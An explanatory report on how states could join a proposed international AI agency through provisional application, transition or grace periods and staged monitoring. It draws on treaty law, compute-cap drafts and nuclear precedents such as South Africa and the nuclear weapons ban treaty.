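# Phased accession, transition periods and provisional status in proposals for an international AI agency

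## What it means to join an agreement before meeting its terms

Phased accession lets a state join an international agreement before it can meet all of the agreement's terms. Treaties on trade, weapons and the environment have long allowed this by giving newcomers extra time or a lesser status at first. Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and some governments have proposed an international agency for artificial intelligence. In the stricter proposals, the agency would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model and would send inspectors to check. A state joining such an agency would need new laws, a list of its advanced chips and an office to deal with the inspectors. Its companies might also be halfway through work that the agency forbids. The founders would have to decide which requirements a state must meet when it joins and how long it has to meet the rest.

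### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the common rules on making treaties. A state that helped to negotiate a treaty normally signs the finished text, but for most major treaties the signature does not yet bind it. To ratify the treaty, the government gets whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and then deposits a formal document of consent with the treaty's official keeper. A state that did not sign can join later by accession, which means becoming a party to a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed. Accession binds as fully as ratification does, but the terms are already written, and a state that wants different ones has to get the existing members to agree to them as it joins.

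A state can still consent to a treaty some time before the treaty binds it. A treaty binds its parties from the date it enters into force, which is often the day when enough states have ratified it. For each state that joins afterwards, it enters into force on a separate date. The Vienna Convention is dated 23 May 1969 but did not enter into force until 27 January 1980. The United States signed it and has never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law, which binds states without any treaty.

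The Convention has two rules for this interval, and Article 18 is the weaker one. Under it, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The same duty applies to a state that has consented to be bound and is waiting for the treaty to enter into force, unless the wait is unduly long.

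Article 18 requires much less than compliance. A signatory of an AI treaty would not have to keep to the training limit or declare its chips. It would only have to avoid acts that defeat the treaty's purpose. Building the system that the treaty is meant to prevent would surely be such an act, and hiding a stock of chips shortly before the first declaration probably would be too. It is less clear whether a training run somewhat over the limit would count. A latecomer that never signed has no obligations under Article 18 until it accedes.

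Article 25, the stronger rule, covers provisional application, in which a state agrees to follow all or part of a treaty before it is formally in force for that state. The treaty itself can provide for this, or the negotiating states can agree to it in some other way. The fullest account of the practice is the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Guide clarifies the law but is not binding. The UN General Assembly welcomed it without a vote in *Provisional application of treaties* (2021). Two of the Commission's reasons for using provisional application fit AI rather well. The matter may be urgent, or the negotiating states may want to build trust before the treaty takes full effect. Some groups of states use provisional application routinely. All but 11 of the 59 treaties in a collection from the Economic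 Community of West African States provided for it.

One definition that the International Law Commission cites describes provisional application as "binding adherence" to a treaty's terms before entry into force, so a state that applies a treaty provisionally has done more than express goodwill. States can choose which parts to apply. The Commission mentions clauses that set up monitoring bodies, which may begin work at this stage. An AI agency's inspectors could therefore, in principle, visit a state whose parliament had not yet voted on the treaty. A state that joins late can continue to apply the treaty provisionally after it has entered into force for the others.

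The weakness of provisional application is that a state can leave easily. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, provisional application ends for a state when it tells the others that it does not intend to become a party, and Article 25 of the Vienna Convention sets no notice period. Domestic law can also limit the practice, and the International Law Commission insists that it is not a way to bypass domestic procedures. Provisional application can also last longer than planned. The European Union and the United Kingdom applied their trade agreement provisionally from 1 January 2021, and had to agree in February to extend the arrangement, which ended on 30 April.

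### What an AI agency would ask of its members

Proposals usually start with a training cap, which forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP, the arithmetic operations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most regulate models by the computation used to train them. Training computation is a crude measure of danger, but models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and it requires chips, which come from few suppliers and which inspectors can count.

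Proposals differ widely on the compute threshold. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues list for international agreements range from 10²¹ FLOP (a one followed by 21 zeros) to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some drafts set more than one threshold. Tolga Bilge's treaty would allow only a joint international laboratory to conduct training runs above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

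*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts. Published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. Companies had passed that cap before the draft appeared. By the estimates it uses, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Joining would therefore require China or the United States to stop training runs of a size that their companies already carry out.

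To check compliance with a cap, an agency has to know where the chips are. The MIRI draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022. A set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents is a covered chip cluster, which its owner must declare and the agency must monitor. Rough arithmetic shows why the threshold is so low. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and perhaps half that in practice. Sixteen of them would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and about four years to reach the cap. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would pass the cap in a little over two days, so a month without inspection would leave time for a dozen runs of that size.

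Inspection has to cover both the chips and how they are used. Scher and colleagues would first have monitors determine whether a cluster is running existing models or training new ones. To find undeclared chips, they would combine national intelligence, supply-chain records, power-consumption data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspect site. Scholefield and colleagues would add audits of the models themselves and of each developer's security and governance, under a network of AI safety institutes with the authority to pause development. Each member would also need a national authority, as parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention do, to license training runs, collect declarations and receive inspectors.

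The cap is likely to change after a state joins. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, and the review includes a suggestion to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. A state with two years to comply may therefore have to meet a stricter cap than the one it agreed to.

### Five ways to let a state in early

Treaty makers have five main devices for a state that is not ready. The examples in the table are invented.

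| Device | Meaning | Example in an AI agency |
|---|---|---|
| Observer seat | The state may attend and usually speak, but has no vote and does not carry the members' duties. | A government joins the debate on the training cap while its own companies train above it. |
| Provisional application | The state agrees to follow the treaty, or parts of it, before it is formally in force for that state. | A president admits inspectors to data centres while the legislature is still debating ratification. |
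| Transition period | For a fixed time after joining, some duties do not yet bind in full. | A new member has two years before it must license every large training run. |
| Grace period | The state has time to end an activity already under way that the treaty forbids. | A company has ninety days to wind down a training run that it began before its country joined. |
| Staged monitoring | Sites come under declaration and inspection in a set order instead of all at once. | Inspectors start with the largest data centres and reach clusters of a few dozen chips in the third year. |

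A grace period covers only work that began before the state joined, so anyone who starts a new forbidden project breaks the rules from the day of joining. During a transition period, the state may still start such projects to the extent that the duty does not yet bind it.

The harm a delay does depends on whether it postpones a duty or only the verification of that duty. Suppose a state joins an agency that caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. If the cap does not bind the state for two years, its companies may lawfully and openly train at five times that level, and the other members can count those runs and decide whether to accept them. If the cap binds at once but inspectors reach the data centres only after two years, the same run is a breach, and the other members may well never learn of it. Delayed verification therefore lets a dishonest government keep its large runs while an honest one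 gives them up.

Transition and grace periods defer duties, and staged monitoring defers verification. Provisional application brings duties forward, and verification too if the state accepts inspectors early. An observer has no duties to defer. In practice, deferring a duty can also defer verification. Inspectors work from a state's chip declarations, so if the state has an extra year to file them, nobody can properly check its compliance with the cap during that year. Other states can usually get some idea of what is going on from chip sales, power consumption and informants before the first inspector arrives. Deferring verification is more dangerous when this information is poor.

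### The position in late 2026

No international body can inspect a frontier AI developer or cap its training. The UN General Assembly established a Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their purpose as assessing evidence and building agreement among countries. China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed on a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and on a channel for AI incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The dialogue had begun by November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as cited by the Russian state outlet Sputnik International in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

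Both companies and governments have proposed something stronger. On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States and including China (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). Lehane compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and has China as a member. He said it could be built by connecting the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with other countries' AI safety institutes. Lehane said that China could "potentially participate", but his reported remarks do not include terms for its participation. White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

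OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed in July with an article in the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) summarises his proposal as a forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries that take part and follow the rules. This access would give countries a reason to join, but it works as an inducement only if the forum can tell who is following the rules, and Altman left open how they would be enforced.

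The clearest official text is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September with signatures from leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Its signatories ask UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene governments once AI capabilities pass certain thresholds. The text gives no further detail about the institution and does not cover how a state would join. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India were not among them, although the British prime minister wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency. At the same UN General Assembly, the United States was rejecting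 any push to regulate AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

Which countries would need easier entry terms depends on who founds the agency. In OpenAI's version, the United States writes the rules and China joins later. If the signatories of the September call went ahead alone, both countries, where most frontier development happens, would join later. They would have the most development to stop and the most bargaining power over how soon they had to stop it.

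Nothing since then has settled the matter. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which six governments and ten companies signed on 9 November, promises common methods for evaluating models but places oversight with national authorities. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework with independent oversight for managing AI risk. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the two leading powers compete.

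An international AI agency, if one is created, could time entry in four main ways. The strictest is to admit only states that comply in full from the start. It could also let states join first and comply by fixed dates. It could begin with light duties and tighten them for all members together. Or it could give unready states a lesser status, as observers, associates or provisional members. All four risk indefinite delay. Under the first, a state that cannot comply may stay outside, and under the other three, a temporary allowance may never end.

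## The case for full compliance from the start

On the strictest view of entry, a state should meet an agreement's terms on the day it joins or within a few weeks. It should complete anything that would take longer before it joins. The AI proposals closest to this view specify the rules but mostly leave open how a state would come under them. The case for strict entry therefore has to come from their deadlines and their arguments for having a cap.

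### Thirty days in one draft, 120 in another

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, sets the shortest deadline. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it. For any state that ratified or acceded later, it would take effect on the 30th day after that state deposited its document of consent. The treaty has no transition clause, so each state would have to prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP (the same cap as in the MIRI draft) and regulate systems above 10²¹ FLOP as soon as the treaty took effect for it.

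The state decides when to deposit the document, which makes the thirty days less harsh. A government could spend two years passing laws and winding down its companies' projects, and deposit only when it was ready. Until then it would not be a member, so nobody would inspect its data centres, and it would have at most a signatory's weak duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention.

Miotti is much less strict about verification. Members must report their large concentrations of chips, but the treaty sets no date for the first report. Members promise only to negotiate in good faith over access for independent evaluators and an international agency to check compliance. A new member would therefore have to obey the cap within a month but might not be inspected for years.

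Scher and colleagues treat training and chips separately. Their ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP has no delay and no grace period for a run that is nearly finished. A government that discovers a larger run under way must report it and halt it, and the run can resume only if the Coalition Technical Body, the agency's technical arm, approves. For chips, each member has 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to locate its covered chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of what they contain. (An appendix is more patient and allows up to two years for the smallest clusters.)

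The draft is strict mainly because activities must wait until inspectors are ready. In an ordinary transition period, a state can continue an activity before the duty that governs it applies. Under the draft, a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, so a new member without inspectors cannot lawfully start one. If the Technical Body decides that it cannot verify what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off and someone must keep checking that they stay off. Factories whose output nobody can track must stop making AI chips.

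These rules close much of the gap in the 2023 treaty, but inspectors still cannot check clusters they do not know about. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are, and that locating them could take days or weeks. The sites missed during the 120 days would therefore be mostly smaller ones.

### The late joiner's missing clock

None of the MIRI draft's fifteen articles covers signature, ratification or accession, or states how the agreement enters into force, although the 120-day deadline for having chips in declared facilities runs from that date. The omission matters little for the founders, who all start together. For a state that joins in the third year, the text has at least two readings. If the deadline runs from when the agreement first took effect, it passed long before the state joined, and the state must comply on its first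 day. If the agreement enters into force separately for each new member, as many treaties do, the state has 120 days from its own entry.

It is hard to tell which of these the drafters intended, and they may not have considered the question. They expect the coalition to grow to include as many countries as possible. The Executive Council could settle the matter, since it can amend the agreement by consensus. Its only initial members are the United States and China, so a latecomer's timetable would depend on what those two governments were willing to allow.

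*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same 120-day period and also lacks an article on accession. Its institutions are broader, with an annual conference in which every member has a vote.

Taiwan is the one unusual entrant that Scher and colleagues discuss. It produces most of the world's AI chips, and its legal status is in dispute. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, which would avoid the problem of Taiwan's status without giving it extra time to comply.

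### Models and chips that already exist

A state cannot join with no models above the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because companies have already trained some and released several of them publicly. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the cap as of mid-2025. Anyone who has downloaded a released model can keep using it, and no government could realistically collect all the copies. The draft therefore lets people run old models but limits further training of them to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the cap for new models. This limit is meant to stop developers from building a much stronger model on top of a large old one.

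Miotti's treaty is stricter, at least as written, because its operative clause prohibits possessing and using systems above the cap as well as developing them. Read literally, the clause would give a new member thirty days to outlaw every copy of every such model, including copies on private computers. The paper's abstract describes only a ban on development, so the clause may be broader than Miotti intended. A government could pass such a law within thirty days but could hardly enforce it.

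The MIRI rule has its own weakness with late joiners. A country could stay outside for two years, train a model at a hundred times the cap, and then join. The training article forbids members to train such models but does not forbid them to use existing ones, so the newcomer could apparently keep using a model that no founding member was allowed to make. An accession clause could address this, for example by requiring the newcomer to retire any model it trained above the cap after the agreement began.

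The rules for chips would be less strict than those for training. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are once monitoring equipment is in place. Clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into shared facilities, where their owners would use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. Governments might buy some chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who bring theirs in. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so that nobody could report a few thousand as broken and repair them later.

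Scher and colleagues considered a much harsher agreement, under which states would destroy their existing chips and dismantle the industry that makes them. A country that later broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI and were optimistic that monitoring would work. Governments might be able to win domestic support for full compliance in the form they chose, because companies that must stop training larger models can still earn money from the ones they have.

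This concession depends on old models being fairly harmless to run. In August 2025 the drafters judged that existing systems did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence research by themselves. They also wrote that once a model could automate much of AI development, an agreement would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. The concession therefore becomes riskier with each year of AI progress before an agreement, but without it a state would have to give up more to join.

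### Certifying a whole country

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a standard that countries can meet without stopping their largest projects. An International AI Organization would certify states rather than companies or models. To be certified, a state would have to write the international standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. The standards might require licences for training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies that conduct them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell chips to those states.

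The paper says very little about timing. The organization certifies states "if they achieve and maintain full compliance", and the paper describes no provisional or partial certificate. It mentions extra time once, when it suggests that certification could optionally depend on a state having put the trade restrictions into its own laws, a condition that would apply "after some lead time". The paper does not specify how long this lead time would be, and it covers only the trade restrictions.

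The organization would help states that are slow to comply by advising them on building a regulator, and it could inspect AI companies on behalf of states that had none. Trager and colleagues expect that some countries would use this service to enter the international market sooner. This is a sensible answer for a small state that lacks staff, but a large state that has the staff and does not want the rules would get nothing from it.

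One of the paper's models is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and assesses whether countries meet them. The paper reports that 36% of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2012 and 76% in 2022, and rightly cites this rise as a success. The figures also suggest how long full compliance can take when a country's whole legal system has to be certified. An organization that had insisted on full compliance in 2012 would have left nearly two-thirds of countries uncertified. The paper mentions the Task Force's "grey" and "black" lists of weak jurisdictions but doesn't propose an intermediate grade for AI.

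### Why wait for nobody

The main reason for strictness is that a single violator could cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues compare their agreement with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low even though India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving it. They do not think an AI agreement could absorb such failures, writing that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". *If Anyone Builds It* compares the danger of one such system to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that is right, a two-year exemption for one country exposes every other member for two years. It would also be impossible to set a safe size for the exemption, because nobody can reliably predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

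This argument supports strict entry only if strict terms would end large training runs everywhere soonest, and that has to be shown separately. A country that trains at a given scale is equally dangerous whether it is outside the agreement or an exempt member, so someone who believes that one violator is enough should care about when each country stops. Suppose a government would join now if it had two years to comply, but would otherwise stay out for five. Strict terms would then add three years of large training runs.

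*If Anyone Builds It* advises governments against smaller steps that merely keep open the option of stopping later, which is part of the case for full compliance from the start. Its drafters believe the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues are more open to a gradual approach, and sketch six stages by which governments might build up to the agreement they propose and then go beyond it.

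A delay would also encourage companies that know when the cap will bind them to finish their largest training runs before that date, especially if they may keep running the models they finish. By the MIRI draft's figures for chip speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run about a thousand times larger than the cap in the 120 days that members have to register their chips.

Even with strict entry, a government that expects to join can let its companies race in the months before it deposits its document of consent. The reward for racing depends on what the companies may keep afterwards. A ban on possessing large models, like the one in the 2023 treaty, would remove most of the reward, but it would be very hard to enforce and would require members to give up more. The MIRI draft requires them to give up less by letting companies keep their old models, which preserves a reason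 to race. Its limit on further training reduces the reward, but a company could still earn a good deal from running a very large model unchanged.

The last reason is distrust. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they fear that this suspicion could bring down the whole agreement. They are therefore wary of their own suggestion that members might declare their largest data centres first and smaller ones later, since a staged approach could give states more chances to hide chips and set up secret sites. They also note that members may come to see the agreement as unfair if some sites are inspected less strictly than others.

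The same reasoning counts against letting countries start at different times. If Chinese companies had to stop in January and American ones the following January, China would have to trust the United States to keep its word after a year's advantage. Few governments would accept that from a rival. But giving an extra year to a country with no frontier developers and only a few hundred advanced chips would hardly alarm anyone, provided that foreign companies could not move their training there.

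### South Africa's precedent

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on terms close to full compliance from the start. By the end of the 1980s it had secretly built six nuclear bombs and begun a seventh. The treaty recognises only states that tested a device before 1967 as nuclear powers, so South Africa could not join and keep its arsenal. President F. W. de Klerk ordered an end to the programme in 1990. Engineers took the weapons apart, and South Africa joined in July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons.

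South Africa then had to show that it had kept nothing back. It declared its nuclear material under an agreement with the IAEA, and inspectors checked whether the declaration was complete. They used years of operating records from the enrichment plants to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plants could have produced, then compared that estimate with the declared amount. This work began before the government admitted that the bombs had existed, which de Klerk did in March 1993. The IAEA then brought in weapons specialists, who examined the records of the dismantling, visited the former weapons sites and saw that the shafts dug for underground tests were made unusable. Later that year the agency reported that it had found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

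South Africa's case appeals to supporters of strict entry because its government gave up a working arsenal before joining, and the treaty's members did not have to bargain over a timetable. South Africa met the central rule on the day it joined, but even in this case the other members had no good way of knowing that until about two years later, in 1993.

An AI agency could repeat only part of the check. The amount of enriched uranium a plant produces depends on what went in, so inspectors can reconstruct the total and look for a shortfall. Inspectors could do much the same with chips by comparing a country's declarations with manufacturers' sales records. But a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy exactly, and a hidden copy would leave no shortfall. Inspectors could still make sure that no large cluster was running the copy.

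The politics were also unusually favourable. South Africa was dismantling apartheid and wanted to end its international isolation, and the wars on its borders had wound down. The bombs brought in no revenue, and the public did not know about them. By contrast, a government that joined an AI agency would give up further growth in one of its most valuable industries, and the companies and their shareholders would know it.

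### The countries that would stay out

The obvious objection is that strict entry would keep out the states that matter most. A country with no large training runs can comply on the first day, but its membership does little to reduce the danger. The countries that would have to stop the most training have the strongest reasons to refuse. Because the 2023 treaty needs only two ratifications, it could take effect between two states that have never trained a large model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows the same pattern. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons and joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel kept theirs and are still outside.

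Scher and colleagues reply that the two most important countries, the United States and China, must join at the start. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the cap elsewhere, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. They therefore make the two countries the founders and expect nearly all others to follow, either out of concern about the risk or because of the founders' influence.

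Countries that stayed out would also be at a disadvantage. Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to non-members, but would normally allow chip sales among themselves. The drafters see access to chips as a reason to join, and would add economic sanctions if it was not enough. As a last resort, members could sabotage or attack facilities they believed were being used to develop superintelligence, in member and non-member countries alike. Trager and colleagues rely on trade alone, and suggest that a small group of countries could start and that others would join to avoid losing access to the group's markets.

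States with more bargaining power would get concessions other than extra time. Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other countries with large economies or armed forces, will join only if it suits their interests. They leave open which of these countries would sit on the Executive Council, and they allow less intrusive inspection of military and intelligence data centres. A reluctant power could therefore bargain over its seat and how inspectors would work, without changing the cap or the 120 days.

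This reply is persuasive for most countries. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. A country that has to buy its chips from abroad could not hold out for long against both superpowers, though China could hold out longer because it has begun to make notable AI chips of its own.

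The reply does not cover a coalition that begins without the United States or China, such as the signatories of the September 2026 call, because it relies on pressure that comes mainly from those two countries. Strict terms would give both a reason to stay away, and the founders would have few ways to persuade them to join. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to halt AI development, and the abstract of their July 2026 conference version still says the political will is missing. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would accept strict terms, but they offer much less guidance on dealing with a half-convinced government that might agree to a cap if it had a year or two to prepare.

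## The case for joining first and complying by fixed dates

A half-convinced government might accept a training cap if it could join now and close its largest projects over the next year or two. On this view, the agency should admit such a state if it declares every forbidden project when it joins and accepts a closing date for each. The state would be a full member from the start, would let inspectors in and would start no new forbidden work. It would be in breach if a project ran past its date.

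### Why willing states comply late

The theory comes from *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), by two American lawyers. It argued that states usually fall short of their treaties because the wording is unclear, the government lacks the means to carry out its promise, or the change takes time, rather than because they decided to cheat. Realist scholars, who expect states to break any treaty that no longer serves their interests, would rely on sanctions instead. Chayes and Chayes thought sanctions were costly and hard to organise, and doubted that they worked.

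Whether a state is able to comply with a treaty depends on whose behaviour the treaty has to change. Only governments test nuclear weapons, so any state, however poor, can obey a ban on testing them in the atmosphere. A treaty that cuts sulphur dioxide by 30% also binds governments, but power companies and drivers produce the gas. The government has to pass a law, write detailed regulations, find people who understand the industry and enforce the rules. Rich countries struggle with this too. Iraq's secret nuclear programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose governments were presumably the most willing and able to control such exports.

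An AI agreement would contain both kinds of duty. A government generally knows which of its companies train the largest models and can order them to stop, which is not much harder than cancelling its own bomb test. Finding and registering every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents is more like the sulphur problem. Limited means are therefore a reason to allow extra time for the chip register and the national regulator, but little reason to let a large training run continue.

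Chayes and Chayes wrote that sensible drafters expect a considerable lag before some or all parties comply, and that a transition will happen whether or not the treaty provides for one. The United States and the Soviet Union planned for this in START, their 1991 agreement to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, which spread the cuts over seven years in stages of three, two and two years. Without such a plan, a slow state is in breach from the day it joins, and the other members cannot tell how long to wait before objecting.

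The weak point of this argument is its assumption that most states mean to comply. Chayes and Chayes acknowledged that statistics cannot prove or disprove this assumption, and that some governments had joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of keeping them. Intermediate deadlines would help distinguish slow governments from insincere ones, because an insincere government would have to miss the first deadline, or fake compliance, years before the last one.

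Chayes and Chayes also thought that parties should aim for an acceptable overall level of compliance, which may be well short of perfect. That standard is reasonable for late paperwork, but anyone who fears that a single large training run could end in catastrophe will accept almost no violations of the cap itself.

### Two routes into the nuclear weapons ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, shows how to write a clause that lets states join first and comply by a fixed date. *Setting the Deadline for Nuclear Weapon Destruction* (Kütt and Mian, 2019) explains that Article 4 gives a nuclear-armed state two routes. The state can destroy its weapons and then join, much as South Africa did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or join and then destroy them.

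A state that destroys its weapons before joining still has time to arrange verification afterward. It must open talks on an inspection agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force for it, and have the agreement in force within 18 months, according to the treaty text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

A state that joins with its weapons must take them out of operational status immediately and destroy them as soon as possible, no later than a deadline common to all such states. It must also negotiate a legally binding plan with an international authority, and the plan must also cover the rest of its weapons programme, including the closure or conversion of its factories.

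The treaty left the length of the deadline to the first meeting of its parties, in Vienna in June 2022. No nuclear-armed state had joined, so the deadline was set entirely by countries without nuclear weapons. South Africa, which had dismantled its own bombs, prepared the working paper on deadlines.

The United Nations' *Report of the first Meeting of States Parties* (2022) records the parties' decision to give a state at most ten years to destroy its nuclear weapons. The parties may grant an extension of up to five years, but only for unexpected difficulties and only for as long as the work strictly requires. A state that asks for one must explain what went wrong and submit a new plan that deals with it. Countries that host another state's nuclear weapons must have them removed within 90 days, and the decision does not provide for an extension.

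In 2022 the parties had not yet chosen the authority that would negotiate and verify these plans. They gave the question to a working group, so nobody could yet check that a state had met the clause's deadline. The clause is a useful model for drafters, but no state has used it, and its offer of ten years has not yet persuaded any nuclear-armed state to join. The treaty had 66 parties at the time of the meeting, according to Hernández and Kimball (2022), in *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty*, and NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW)* listed 73 in April 2026, none of them nuclear-armed.

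### How to choose the number of years

The ten-year limit has a technical basis. Kütt and Mian started from the rate at which countries had dismantled nuclear weapons, which was more than 100,000 in about 70 years, or over 1,400 a year on average. At that rate, dismantling the nearly 14,000 weapons that remained in 2019 would take about a decade.

They then checked whether individual countries could keep up. The United States had about 6,185 warheads and would have to dismantle 620 a year. It had managed more than 1,500 a year in the early 1990s, but only about 300 a year between 1999 and 2017. They also estimated the time needed from the number of eight-hour shifts it takes to dismantle each type of warhead. Working one shift a day, the United States would finish in a little under nine years if it dismantled nine warheads at once, or in 20 years if it dismantled four at once.

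Kütt and Mian thought ten years was realistic, partly because a state that joined would have to stop assembling and modernising warheads and could use the same plants and workers to take them apart. They worried most about accidents, because most nuclear-armed states do this work at only one or two sites, and contamination could close a site for a long time. They therefore suggested a possible extension of ten years, twice as long as the parties later allowed.

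Kütt's statement to the Vienna meeting, *Deadlines for nuclear-armed states and nuclear hosting states* (2022), listed four things to examine before setting a deadline: the steps involved, the facilities available, the possible difficulties, and the time the work takes. For host countries, Kütt looked at past withdrawals of American and Soviet weapons from Cuba, East Germany, Taiwan, Hungary, South Korea and Greece. Each took less than 90 days after the decision. Ban Monitor's *Setting the deadline for nuclear weapon destruction under the TPNW* had suggested a limit of up to three years for the same task. Without the historical record, the parties might well have set a deadline many times longer than the work needed.

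An AI agency could use the same method but should expect much shorter periods, because stopping a training run doesn't involve handling plutonium and high explosives. The slow parts would be legal and administrative, and each duty could have its own deadline. For instance, a country that only hosts a foreign company's data centre might need weeks to stop forbidden work there but a year to set up a regulator.

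A technical estimate of this kind measures what a state can do, but a government that could finish in four years may still take all ten. Kütt reminded the meeting that the deadlines were upper limits and that the treaty requires destruction as soon as possible. That requirement is hard to enforce unless the plan also sets interim dates.

### What the AI proposals phase in

The phases in several AI proposals are mostly stages in setting up the agency or the wider system of rules. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024), written for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives the most detailed timetable. The IAIGO would enforce a moratorium on unauthorised development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across many kinds of intellectual work. Launching the organization would take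 five to seven years. Governments would spend the first one or two on the treaty and the next two or three on recruiting members and testing the monitoring.

Full enforcement of the moratorium would come only in the last phase. This phase starts three to four years after the treaty's adoption according to one part of the plan, and in the fifth year according to the timeline in the appendix. Early members would have until then to close their projects, but only because the agency would not be ready sooner. The plan doesn't mention a similar period for a country that joins in the eighth year.

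Christoph uses the term "phased entry" for arrangements that would let hesitant countries observe at first and join later without significant penalties, and let countries worried about their sovereignty opt in to particular parts without ratifying the whole treaty. Neither arrangement sets a date by which a member must end a project. The only fixed period for individual cases applies to offenders. An organisation under sanctions for the gravest violations could have the sanctions lifted after showing full compliance for 24 months.

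The other recent proposal is *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), which the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva published in July. Its binding rules would cover only systems that took at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP to train and showed capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems. Below that level, countries would cooperate voluntarily on shared safety tests and incident reports, and Stauffacher wants them to start without waiting for the binding treaty. The paper contains no terms for accession, transition or winding down a project. The threshold is so high that most countries would have nothing to wind down, but the agency would most need the few that did as members.

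*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, also has phases, but they describe goals for the whole world, not a timetable for a country that joins while running forbidden projects. The first phase is a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, and the later ones concern stable international institutions and safe advanced AI.

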